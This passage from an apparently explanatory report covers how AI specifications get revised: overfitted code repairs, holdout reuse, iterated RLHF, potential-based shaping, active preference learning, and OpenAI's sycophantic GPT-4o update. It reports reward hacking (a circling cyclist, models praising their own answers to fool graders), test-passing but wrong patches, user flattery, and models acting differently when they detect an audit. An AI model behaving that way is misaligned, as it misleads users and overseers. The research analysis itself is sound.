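*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes a typical overfitted repair. A charting program crashed when cloning an empty data series, because its cloning method used a function that copies a range of items, and an empty series has no valid range. Claude's patch added a special case for empty series and kept the unsuitable function for all the others. The developers had intended a different way of cloning, which would have worked for every series. Such patches, which pass all the developers' tests but are still wrong, made up about 16% of the faulty repairs in the study.

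Repeated revision can also damage correct code. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) studied language models that repeatedly search the same code for bugs until they find none. In some runs, the model entered cycles of fixing things that were not bugs. This happened more often when the model made small separate edits than when it rewrote the whole file.

*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that overfitting results from using tests as a partial specification, so better repair tools cannot eliminate it. That may be right in general, but Smith and Ahmed both found that the rate of overfitting varies a great deal with the quality of the tests.

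### Why a test set wears out

Held-out tests give a fair estimate of a revision only if it was chosen independently of their results. Once a team uses those results to choose its next revision, that revision is partly fitted to the tests.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label of +1 or −1, and split them evenly into a training set and a holdout set. Their simulated analyst found attributes that correlated with the label in the training set and, in what looks like good practice, kept only those that also did so in the holdout set. The analyst then combined 500 of these attributes into a predictor and tested it on the same holdout set. It scored over 63%, although no predictor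 could do better than 50% on new data.

The score comes from adding up many small chance correlations. An attribute passed the check if its correlation with the label in the holdout was at least 0.01 in the right direction, and the ones that passed averaged about 0.015 by chance. One such attribute is useless for prediction on its own. When the analyst adds up 500 of them, the combined signal is 500 × 0.015 and the noise grows only as √500, so the signal is about 0.34 times the noise. This is enough to predict 63% of the labels in this holdout, but the signal does not carry over to new records.

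Dwork and colleagues also show how to limit this overfitting. Suppose a team has 1,000 test cases drawn at random from use. If the team chooses a specification without looking at them, the chance that the measured pass rate is off by more than ten percentage points is at most about four in a billion. If the team instead chooses after seeing k yes-or-no results from these cases, such as whether version 7 beat version 6, the limit on this risk is 2ᵏ times as large, because there are 2ᵏ possible sequences of results and each could have led to a different specification. The limit is still below 1% after 21 results, but after 28 it exceeds 100% and no longer provides any guarantee. These figures are for the worst case, and real revisions seldom exploit every accident in a test set.

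A team can reuse the same 1,000 cases many more times if it asks a question that usually has the same answer. Suppose it asks only whether a version does much worse on the holdout than on the visible tests, and retires the holdout after the third yes. Over 100 checks, this allows at most 166,751 different sequences of answers, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ for unrestricted yes-or-no answers, and keeps the risk below 0.1%.

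Thresholdout, an algorithm in the same paper, automates a version of this rule. The analyst submits a question, such as how accurate a predictor is. If the training set and the holdout give similar answers, the algorithm returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer plus random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering. On the random labels, it kept the predictor from overfitting to the holdout. When 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, the analyst still found a good predictor. These experiments used a less cautious version of the algorithm than the proof requires.

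In practice, heavy reuse has done less harm than this theory suggests. By 2019, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet test set for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but gains on the old set corresponded to even larger gains on the new one. If the gains had come from overfitting to the old set, they should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images in the new set.

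Image benchmarks probably resist overfitting because they are large, with 50,000 images in the usual ImageNet test, and because researchers normally learn only one overall score per model. The student programmers also saw only a total score, but it came from ten tests or fewer. Someone revising a chatbot's policy may read 50 failed conversations and write a rule for each. This uses much more information from a much smaller set, so the ImageNet finding is weak evidence that such revisions will avoid overfitting.

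### Whether repeated rounds of feedback help

Using fresh cases in every round avoids the problem of reuse. Chatbot developers often do this by repeating RLHF with new human preferences between the latest chatbot's answers. Each round gives the reward model examples of whatever the chatbot learned to exploit in the latest training.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process with a simulated evaluator. A 7-billion-parameter language model supplied the preferences, and reward models about a hundredth or a fortieth of its size were trained to predict them. The researchers could therefore compare the reward model's score with the evaluator's. When training goes too far, the reward model's score keeps rising while the evaluator's falls, which is called overoptimization.

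Repeated rounds helped, though the gains shrank after the third. In the first round, the evaluator's score fell below zero when training moved the chatbot far from its starting point. After four rounds, the score stayed positive at similar distances, provided that training restarted from the original model each time. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round under every method the researchers tried.

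Two choices affected the results most. The first was which preferences to train the reward model on. Using the preferences from all rounds so far worked best. With only the latest ones, the reward model had no examples of earlier exploits. The second was where to restart the chatbot. Some runs continued from the previous round's chatbot, which saves computation but keeps any exploits it has learned. These runs overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and their average score from the evaluator stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A better specification may therefore fail to repair a system that has already trained on a bad one.

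The simulation is easier than real conditions in several ways. The evaluator sees the whole answer, so no attributes are hidden, and its standards never change, whereas human graders' criteria can drift. The chatbot also had only 410 million parameters, and a larger one might find exploits that four rounds of preferences would not reveal. But the larger of the two reward models did better, so developers with more computing power might also gain more from each round.

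### A revision that removes a whole class of faults

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. Because success was rare at first, they also rewarded the cyclist for progress toward the goal. They did not penalize it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles, earning reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer.

A designer who saw the cyclist riding in circles might ban circles. The cyclist could then ride figures of eight or go back and forth, as the nearest unblocked strategy pattern predicts. All these routes exploit the same flaw: the cyclist earns reward for approaching the goal and loses none for moving away.

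Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general repair in 1999, called potential-based shaping. Shaping means adding rewards that guide learning, and Booth and colleagues cite this work as a way to do so without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent the change in potential at each step. For the cyclist, the potential can be minus the distance to the goal in meters. Here is an invented lap that starts and ends 100 meters from the goal:

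| Part of the lap | Distance to the goal | Reward for progress only | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the goal | 100 m to 90 m | 10 | +10 |
| Toward the goal | 90 m to 80 m | 10 | +10 |
| Away from the goal | 80 m to 90 m | 0 | −10 |
| Away from the goal | 90 m to 100 m | 0 | −10 |
| Whole lap | 100 m to 100 m | **20** | **0** |

A straight ride to the goal earns 100 points under both schemes. When only progress is rewarded, six laps earn 120 points, so circling scores higher. Under the potential-based scheme, any number of laps earns zero points.

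This holds for every closed route. If the cyclist passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ₋₁, then returns to s₀, its shaping rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = 0.

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The sum doesn't depend on the shape of the route, so the designer doesn't have to anticipate figures of eight.

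If rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, the shaping reward for a move from s to s′ becomes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). After n steps, the discounted total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first term goes to zero as n grows, or is zero when the episode ends in a state whose potential is zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy, so shaping cannot make a worse policy look better than the best one.

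The same method would have helped the experts in the grid game. If the potential is 0.5 when the agent is not thirsty and 0 when it is, the agent gains half a point when it drinks and loses it when thirst returns. The agent then gains nothing by standing at the water, but it still gets a hint that drinking is useful.

Potential-based shaping guarantees only that the added rewards don't change which policy is best. If the original reward is wrong, the best policy under it is still wrong. The guarantee also applies only to the best policy, and a real training run may stop at a worse one. A badly chosen potential can even slow learning.

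### Telling a patch from a general repair

Testing variants of the fault is the most direct way to tell a patch from a general repair. Suppose a reviewer of the age program enters her father's birth date, from 1955, and gets the wrong age. The agent's next version gets it right, but it may compute ages correctly for all early dates or contain a special case for 1955. If it handles only a tenth of the early dates, the chance that it gets five others chosen at random right is one in 100,000. If it handles half of them, the chance is about 3%.

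Five tests can be enough because they all come from the class of cases in which the fault appeared. If that class arises once in 10,000 uses, a team sampling ordinary use would need about 10,000 tests to hit it once. The method's weakness is that somebody has to guess the class. A reviewer who thinks the fault concerns 1955, for example, will test only other dates in 1955. It therefore helps if someone who didn't write the repair writes the variants, and if the agent doesn't see them before the next revision.

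A team can also compare a revision's improvement on the visible cases with its improvement on the held-out ones. A general repair should improve both by similar amounts. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, revision gained 22 passes on the visible tests but only five resolved issues, so less than a quarter of the apparent gain was real. The ratio of held-out to visible improvement is noisy for a single revision, but a team could track it over many, and if it falls over time, recent revisions are mostly patches.

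Another useful test is to change the optimizer by training again with a different algorithm, different settings or a stronger model, and to compare the old and new specifications in each case. A revision that helps only in the original setup is overfit to it. Results from Wolf and colleagues suggest that at least one of these runs should start from scratch, because a system that has already learned an exploit may keep it even under a specification that would never have produced it.

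None of these tests can prove that a revision covers every case. That takes an argument like the canceling sum, which applies even to routes nobody has tried. Such arguments are rare for specifications in ordinary language, but designers can often check a numerical reward before training by adding up the points for a route that ends where it began and achieves nothing. The cyclist's original reward fails this check because each lap earns 20 points. The grid-game reward that made the agent stay at the water also fails, because 200 steps of drinking earn 100 points without the agent eating.

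## Choosing what to observe with active preference learning

Testing variants of a fault helps only if somebody guesses which variants matter. Active preference learning replaces this guess with a calculation. The system assigns a probability to each candidate intent, then chooses the question or test case whose answer should narrow them down the most. In Amin and colleagues' model, letting the system choose the tasks cut the number of corrections from as many as 1,065 to about four.

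### Learning from comparisons

As in RLHF, the question is often which of two behaviors is better. People sometimes choose the worse one, so the system needs a model of how they choose. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their values to the person, r(A) − r(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The chance is 50% if the two are equally good, 88% if A is better by 2 points and 98% if it is better by 4.

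After each answer, the system updates its belief with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each candidate intent by the chance that a person with that intent would have given this answer, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Consider again a car that has learned to drive only on roads without cyclists. Suppose its passenger has one of two intents, each with a probability of 50%. Under "time only", a trip loses 1 point per minute. Under "time and cyclists", it also loses 4 points each time the car passes close to a cyclist. The car can ask the passenger to compare one of two pairs of trips:

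| Question | Trip A | Trip B | Chance of A under "time only" | Chance of A under "time and cyclists" | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 10 minutes | 13 minutes | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |
| Road with a cyclist | 10 minutes, one close pass | 12 minutes, no close pass | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |

The answer about the empty road cannot change the belief, because the passenger would give the same answer under either intent. If the passenger chooses B on the road with a cyclist, the probability of "time and cyclists" rises to 88%, and the same answer to a second such question raises it to 98%. If only one trip in 50 involves a cyclist, a car that asked about random trips would need about 50 questions on average to reach one that could change the belief.

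The last column comes from this formula:

information = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the intent were known.

The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. For the road with a cyclist, the two terms are 1 and 0.53. As *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) notes, one comparison can provide at most 1 bit, so it takes at least ten answers to identify one of 1,000 equally likely intents, even with perfectly chosen questions.

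The second term penalizes questions that people find hard. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, describe a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, somewhere between 0 and 10 meters per second. Splitting the range in half gives the question "4.9 or 5.1?", which nobody can answer reliably. They prove that volume removal, a popular rule for choosing questions, gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options. The formula above gives that question a score of zero. Volume removal still works in practice because the search for a question usually ends at a more useful one.

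In four simulated tasks, Bıyık and colleagues found that a robot learned people's weights faster with information gain than with volume removal. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same result, and that volume removal improved a great deal when people could also answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues also recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks and 12 for a real robot. Each answered 30 questions per task, half from each method. They rated the information-gain questions as easier, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the resulting behavior. The studies with people compared only these two methods, so they do not show how much either improves on random questions. In the simulations, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions.

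Bıyık and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop. Each question has a cost, such as the person's time, and the robot stops when even the best question's expected information doesn't justify its cost. This is the right time to stop because later questions cannot be expected to reveal more than the best one available now. A revision loop with such a rule has a better reason to stop than one that ends after a round without complaints, because it considers whether any available test could still change the conclusion.

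### Reading a written reward as evidence

Designers often write a reward instead of answering comparisons. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat what they write as evidence about their intent, but only in the situations they had in mind. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior where they tested them. If w is the list of true weights, v the list they wrote and E the environment they had in mind, then

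P(v | w, E) ∝ exp(β × the value, under w, of the behavior that v produces in E).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a higher β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about w.

Suppose the car's designers wrote "lose 1 point per minute" while thinking of empty roads. That reward works equally well there whether or not they care about cyclists, so the belief that they do stays at 50%. Now suppose they wrote it for the road with a cyclist, where it makes the car take trip A. Their only alternative was the reward that also penalizes close passes. With β = 1, designers who care only about time would write the simpler reward 88% of the time, and designers who also care about cyclists would write it 12% of the time. Writing it would then be exactly as informative as choosing trip A in the comparison.

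Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world where a robot has to reach a target over dirt and grass. The designer's map had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the terrain on the test maps. A robot that took the reward literally drove straight through it. A robot using inverse reward design remained highly uncertain about the reward weight for lava, because no weight on lava would have changed its behavior on the designer's map. It planned for the worst plausible weight and went around the lava.

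In another version, two sensors classified every kind of terrain on the designer's map the same way, but one classified lava as the target and the other as grass. The designer's reward could have relied on either sensor. The literal robot headed for the lava squares that only looked like the target, a simple case of reward hacking. The cautious robot avoided this by going to the real target, which both sensors classified as the target.

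A cautious robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in the paper's example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to doing better.

### Proposing the next test environment

He and Dragan developed a way to ask such questions, called Assisted Reward Design, in which the system proposes the next environment instead of leaving the designer to come across it. Write Mᵢ for the set of environments in round i and vᵢ for the weights that the designer writes for them. Each round has four steps:

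1. The designer writes weights vᵢ that produce good behavior in every environment in Mᵢ.
2. The system updates its belief about the true weights w. It uses the same kind of evidence as inverse reward design, summed over the set: P(vᵢ | w, Mᵢ) ∝ exp(β × the total value, under w, of the behavior that vᵢ produces in the environments of Mᵢ).
3. It draws 64 candidate environments at random from a large collection. For each one, it calculates how much the designer's next reward should reduce its uncertainty about w.
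4. It adds the best candidate to the set, which becomes Mᵢ₊₁, and the designer revises the reward.

The quantity that the system maximizes in step 3 is

f(E) = H(w | rewards so far) − expected H(w | rewards so far and the one written after adding E),

where H is the uncertainty in the belief. Designers can also write a separate reward for each new environment, which earlier research found less of a burden, and the system then combines the evidence.

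Designers want good behavior after deployment, but the deployment environments are unknown, so the system tries to identify w instead. A robot with the correct w could plan well in any environment. The calculation also takes shortcuts by looking only one round ahead, representing the belief with 500 sampled lists of weights, and assuming that the designer's next reward will equal the true one. Each proposal still requires planning about 32,000 drives, which took four minutes on a cloud server.

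The test task was to merge into the leftmost lane of a three-lane highway, past two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, including speed, steering effort and distance from other cars. The development collection held 274,000 arrangements of cars and cones. The deployment collection held another 91,000, in which the other cars started in a narrower range around the robot car.

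With simulated designers, He and Dragan compared the information method with proposing random environments and with proposing the hardest ones, where cars and cones were closest. The information method produced the best driving in deployment environments, and it also did better than taking the designer's latest reward literally. Hard environments were less useful because they resembled one another and often posed problems that earlier revisions had already solved. The information method sometimes proposed roads that looked easy, including one with only two other cars, where the robot car crashed.

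### The study with robotics experts

Real designers have no known true reward, so in their study with 14 robotics experts, He and Dragan instead counted violations of seven criteria: speeding, driving too slowly, harsh steering or acceleration, hitting a car, hitting an obstacle, leaving the road, and entering the wrong lane. The experts spent ten minutes learning about the features, then designed rewards over four iterations with each method. Across three random starting points, this gave 36 reward designs.

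The rewards from the information method caused the fewest violations in deployment environments. The experts also watched how their current reward behaved in each proposed environment and rated it on a seven-point scale. By these ratings, the information method found more edge cases than the method that proposed hard environments. All the experts came from the researchers' institution and the task was simplified, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

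In several of the worst-rated environments, the car broke none of the seven criteria. In three of these, it narrowly avoided a collision. Tailgating doesn't break any of the criteria either.

The method could find such cases because it never used the criteria. Suppose a collision counts only when two cars come within 1 meter. Under one plausible list of weights, the robot car squeezes past at 1.1 meters, and under another it waits. Neither behavior counts as a violation, so a search for violations would skip this environment. The information method would probably propose it, because the two lists lead to different behavior and the designer's reaction would help tell them apart. The seven criteria are also a specification with gaps, so a team that chooses its tests by counting violations will keep missing whatever the criteria leave out.

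### Asking about behavior that has not happened

He and Dragan's system picks environments from an existing collection. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, create the behavior itself. Their method learns a model of how the environment works, uses it to generate imaginary runs, and asks a person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. It generates four kinds of run:

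- Runs on which several copies of the reward model disagree, to reduce uncertainty.
- Runs that the reward model rates very highly, to expose reward hacking.
- Runs that it rates very badly, to collect examples of danger without causing any.
- Runs unlike any that the person has labeled.

In one task, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap in training but next to it in the test. The early examples showed good states only up and to the right of the starting point, so the reward model inferred that going further in that direction was even better. The method generated imaginary runs to the far corner, and the simulated user labeled them neutral, which corrected the mistake before any agent could exploit it. The finished reward model recognized every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents trained by methods that could get labels only for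 real runs failed 75% of the time.

Choosing the imaginary runs also took fewer labels than drawing them at random from the same model, both in the trap task and in handwritten digit recognition, and it led to better driving in a racing game. But when the test conditions matched the training conditions, Reddy and colleagues found that imaginary runs did no better than real ones, and sometimes worse. The benefit came from preparing for situations that the training environment rarely or never produced.

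These tests used simulated users. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tried the method with real people, in a three-dimensional game where an agent collects apples and must not fall off the edge of a platform. Training caused 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than ordinary reinforcement learning, and the agent collected two of the three apples on average. People spent 160 hours exploring the game to provide data for the simulator and 10 hours giving feedback, so choosing the questions well saved time on the part of the work that already took less of it.

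### When chosen questions mislead

All these calculations assume that the true intent is among the candidates. If the car's candidates scored only travel time, a passenger's choice of the slower trip would look like a mistake, and repeated choices like this would suggest that the passenger enjoys long rides. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that describes terrain by the red, green and blue values of its color. A weighted sum of these three numbers probably cannot rate grass, dirt and lava correctly. In He and Dragan's method, designers can add a feature at any time, and the system then recalculates its belief from all the earlier rewards. But somebody still has to think of the feature, and until then the stopping rule will assign no value to questions about it.

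The simulator or collection also has to contain the situations that matter. He and Dragan acknowledge that if deployment differs drastically from development, the robot may fail in ways nobody anticipated. Reddy and colleagues avoided this problem in the digit task by training their image generator on all ten digits, although the training environment contained only 5 to 9 and the test only 0 to 4. In the apple game, however, removing every recorded fall from the simulator's data made no significant difference to the agent's safety, probably because people had already marked positions near the edge as bad.

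Chosen tests distort estimates of how often a system fails. Suppose 2% of trips involve a cyclist and the car passes too closely on half of those, for a true failure rate of 1%. If half of 100 chosen tests involve a cyclist, about 25 will fail, so a naive estimate of the failure rate would be 25%. This distortion appeared in He and Dragan's experiments, where the car drove much worse in the environments their method proposed than it did on average in deployment.

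A team can correct the estimate by weighting the tests as in importance sampling. Each test with a cyclist would count as 0.04 of a test and each other test as 1.96, which would bring the estimate back to 1%. This works only if every type of situation had some chance of being selected. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) describes a rule for comparing language models that keeps a small chance of selecting comparisons that have become less useful. The paper also suggests dropping those comparisons altogether to save effort, which would make this correction impossible. A simpler solution is to keep a separate random sample for estimating failure rates.

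People's inconsistency causes a different error. The Bradley–Terry model allows for random slips, but the system has to assume how common they are. In the cyclist example, it assumes the passenger answers correctly 88% of the time. If the true figure is 60%, the system will be 88% sure of the intent after one answer when it should be only 60% sure. More answers correct this if the slips are independent, but not if the person keeps making the same mistake or changes standards halfway through, as the graders did in Shankar and colleagues' study. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list systematic errors by designers as a problem for future research.

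Hidden attributes are worse, because the system can become confident of the wrong answer. Suppose two versions of the age program compute the same ages, but one leaks birth dates. The system assigns equal probability to two possibilities: a leak lowers a program's value to the reviewer by 0 points, or by 4. By the formula, asking the reviewer to compare the two versions is expected to yield 0.26 bits of information. But the reviewer cannot see the leak and picks at random. A reviewer who minded leaks and could see them would pick the leaky version only 2% of the time, so the system treats each such pick as strong evidence that the reviewer doesn't care about leaks. After ten questions with five picks each way, it would put the odds of that at more than 500,000 to 1.

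If the system modeled what the reviewer can see, as Lang and Forré propose, it would calculate that every question of this kind has zero value. The system still wouldn't learn the reviewer's view of leaks, but the team would know it needs another way to ask. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to judge behavior in complex tasks, such as running a public transit system or planning a series of drug treatments. Rahtz and colleagues likewise assume that a person can recognize when a run is unsafe or about to become unsafe.

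### Selecting comparisons for language models

Developers of language models have a strong reason to choose comparisons carefully, because models can generate endless pairs of answers and human judgments are expensive. The largest reported gain comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They trained a model with 9 billion parameters using a method that generates 16 answers to each prompt. A hundred small networks then predict which answer in each pair a person would choose, and the method sends a person the pair on which the predictions vary most. For a question about the sentiment of a sentence, it chose the pair "positive" and "Neutral" over the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

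With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Selection accounts for only part of the gain. Ordinary RLHF collected all its comparisons from the original model, while the new method kept updating the model as answers arrived and used a modified training rule that prevents collapse. Asghari and colleagues also tested a version that updated continuously but chose pairs at random, and it too improved a great deal on ordinary RLHF, though less than the full method. The feedback came from a much larger language model trained on real human choices. The paper's figure of a thousandfold gain at a million comparisons is an extrapolation.

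Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, isolated the effect of how answer pairs are selected. They collected answers from 30 models, used different methods to select one pair per prompt, and had a language model judge each pair. They then used the judgments to fine-tune a chatbot and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows improvements over the starting model in percentage points. Differences below 0.8 points for the chatbot, or 2 points for the reward model, could be noise.

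| How the pair was selected | Chatbot, average of four benchmarks | Reward model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that are probably among the best (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One probably good and one probably bad answer (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model, with no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

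Selecting the most uncertain pairs worked worse than random selection for the chatbot and about as well for the reward model. The two methods that selected for a large difference in quality did much better. A chatbot trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs outperformed one trained on 60,000 random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that comparing answers that clearly differ in quality gives a less noisy training signal than comparing two strong answers.

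The last row shows why chatbot benchmarks are a poor measure of learning what people want. That method made no preference queries and treated the larger model's answer as better. Its chatbot improved the most, but its reward model was by far the worst. The reward model column is closer to what a revision loop needs, and in that column the best active method beat random selection by about 6 points, a real but smaller gain.

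*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The method first chose the prompts on which the model's answers were most unpredictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in estimated reward. Each round took about 20 times as long as with random selection. The method did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With random pairs, it lost an average of about 10 to 12 points on general benchmarks because some training runs collapsed, but with selected pairs it lost almost nothing. The study tested only one selection method, and its judges were AI models whose answers cost little. The extra computing time would matter less if each answer came from a paid expert.

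These results disagree partly because the methods use different criteria for which comparisons are useful. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that many methods borrow their criteria from classical experimental design, which does not suit preference data. They report that two algorithms designed for preference data need fewer labels than existing methods. For now, a team should compare any selection method with a random baseline on its own task before adopting it.

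### New criteria and invented scenarios

Choosing better comparisons doesn't help if the rubric lacks a criterion that matters. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes a method that adds criteria during training. At each step, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one from the current model and one from an earlier version. It turns differences that the rubric misses into new criteria, typically about eight per prompt after removing duplicates. This can catch habits that appear only during training. In earlier research, for example, models learned to praise their own answers with phrases like "the following advice is the most relevant", which often fooled the grader.

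The method improved results by up to 8% over training with a fixed rubric. Because it samples its pairs at random, this gain comes from revising the rubric rather than from selecting pairs. The paper also proves that the error in each training step is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a correct criterion therefore lowers this limit, but a criterion that the comparing model cannot infer from the two texts stays missing.

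An automated auditor is a language model that invents a whole scenario, plays the user and any software tools, and adapts to what the tested model does. Another model then scores the conversation. Anthropic's Petri, an open-source auditor released in October 2025, works this way. The scenarios resemble the imaginary runs of Reddy and colleagues, but the auditor usually relies on its own judgment about what to try next instead of explicitly calculating how much information each option would provide.

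A team could measure what this adds by spending the same budget on an auditor and on reviewing a random sample of ordinary conversations, then counting the distinct faults that each reveals. The share of invented scenarios that end badly would not be a fair measure, because it depends on how hard the auditor pushes. Auditors also have some of the limits above. The scoring model cannot detect a leak that the conversation doesn't show, and the tested model may behave differently if it recognizes that the scenario is invented.

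## Revising the specifications of deployed language models

The developer of a deployed language model usually maintains several specifications for it. A published document describes how the model should behave, reward signals shape its behavior during training, and the developer uses a set of tests to decide whether a new version can launch. Revising one of these does not revise the others. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that broke the company's published policy, although it had earned good rewards in training and done well in pre-launch tests.

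### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

The April 11, 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published policy, already contained a rule against sycophancy. Two weeks later, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first statement on the incident linked to that version of the Model Spec, as a copy on the Longterm Wiki shows.

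The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published three days earlier, explained more briefly that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

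Each change had looked beneficial on its own. To see how this can happen, suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users' approval scores the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. Two changes each move 20% of the total weight from the primary signal to approval.

| Weight on users' approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (before the update) | **8.0** | 6.0 |
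| 20% (either change alone) | **7.4** | 6.6 |
| 40% (both changes) | 6.8 | **7.2** |

The flattering answer wins once approval has more than a third of the weight. A team that tried the changes one at a time would see the frank answer win in both trials, so it would approve both changes.

OpenAI tested the combined model with offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions to measure things like coding, mathematics and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

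The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had trained the model to improve. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but that approval was not in doubt. Users judged the advice before they could see its consequences, as did the shoppers who rated a chatbot before learning whether their television had 8K resolution.

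OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, came closer to finding the fault. Some reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed this vague objection against favorable numbers and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision. This one case isn't enough to judge how much weight such misgivings deserve. That would require knowing how often, if ever, testers had similar misgivings about launches that turned out well.

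The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so by Sunday usage data and feedback had made clear a problem that experts had only vaguely sensed. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

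OpenAI then revised its launch process. It began adding tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a launch over problems with honesty, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence is a proxy measure or testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. This broader rule also covers faults that have no test yet, but someone still has to suspect them. OpenAI also planned an early trial for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

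When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that prompts written to elicit sycophantic replies did so less than 6% of the time, down from 14.5% with the latest GPT-4o. In early trials, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI had used sycophancy scores as a reward when it trained GPT-5, so the model could have learned to satisfy the scoring method, and the same doubt applies to the Qwen Team's list of shortcuts. The large drop in ordinary conversations is still fairly good evidence of improvement, though an independent measurement would be better.

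### Gaps and conflicts in written policies

The Model Spec's rule against sycophancy failed because OpenAI did not enforce it in training or testing. Other faults are in the written policy, which may have no rule for some situation, or two rules that conflict.

OpenAI first published the Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times. Some of the revisions concern new ways people use ChatGPT. In its account of the sycophancy incident, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. In October 2025, it added a section to the Model Spec that discourages answers likely to deepen a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. In the terms used earlier for software requirements, this revision reflects both a changed need, because people were using the product differently, and a discovery, because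 OpenAI had been slow to recognize what that use required.

In May 2023, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that was largely a list of short principles. In January 2026, the company replaced it with a much longer document that explains the reasons behind its principles, and said that it expected to keep revising the new document. Reasons can help a model in cases that no rule covers. For example, the reason for a ban on breaking white vases would also apply to blue ones. But reasons leave more to judgment, so two reviewers may disagree about whether an answer complies.

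Developers can look for gaps in these documents before an incident exposes them. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) presents a method with three steps:

1. Generate scenarios that force a choice between two values. For instance, a user might ask for an honest opinion of a eulogy ten minutes before delivering it, which sets honesty against kindness. (This example is invented.) The study generated more than 300,000 scenarios.
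2. Collect answers from several models, twelve in this case, and measure how much they disagree.
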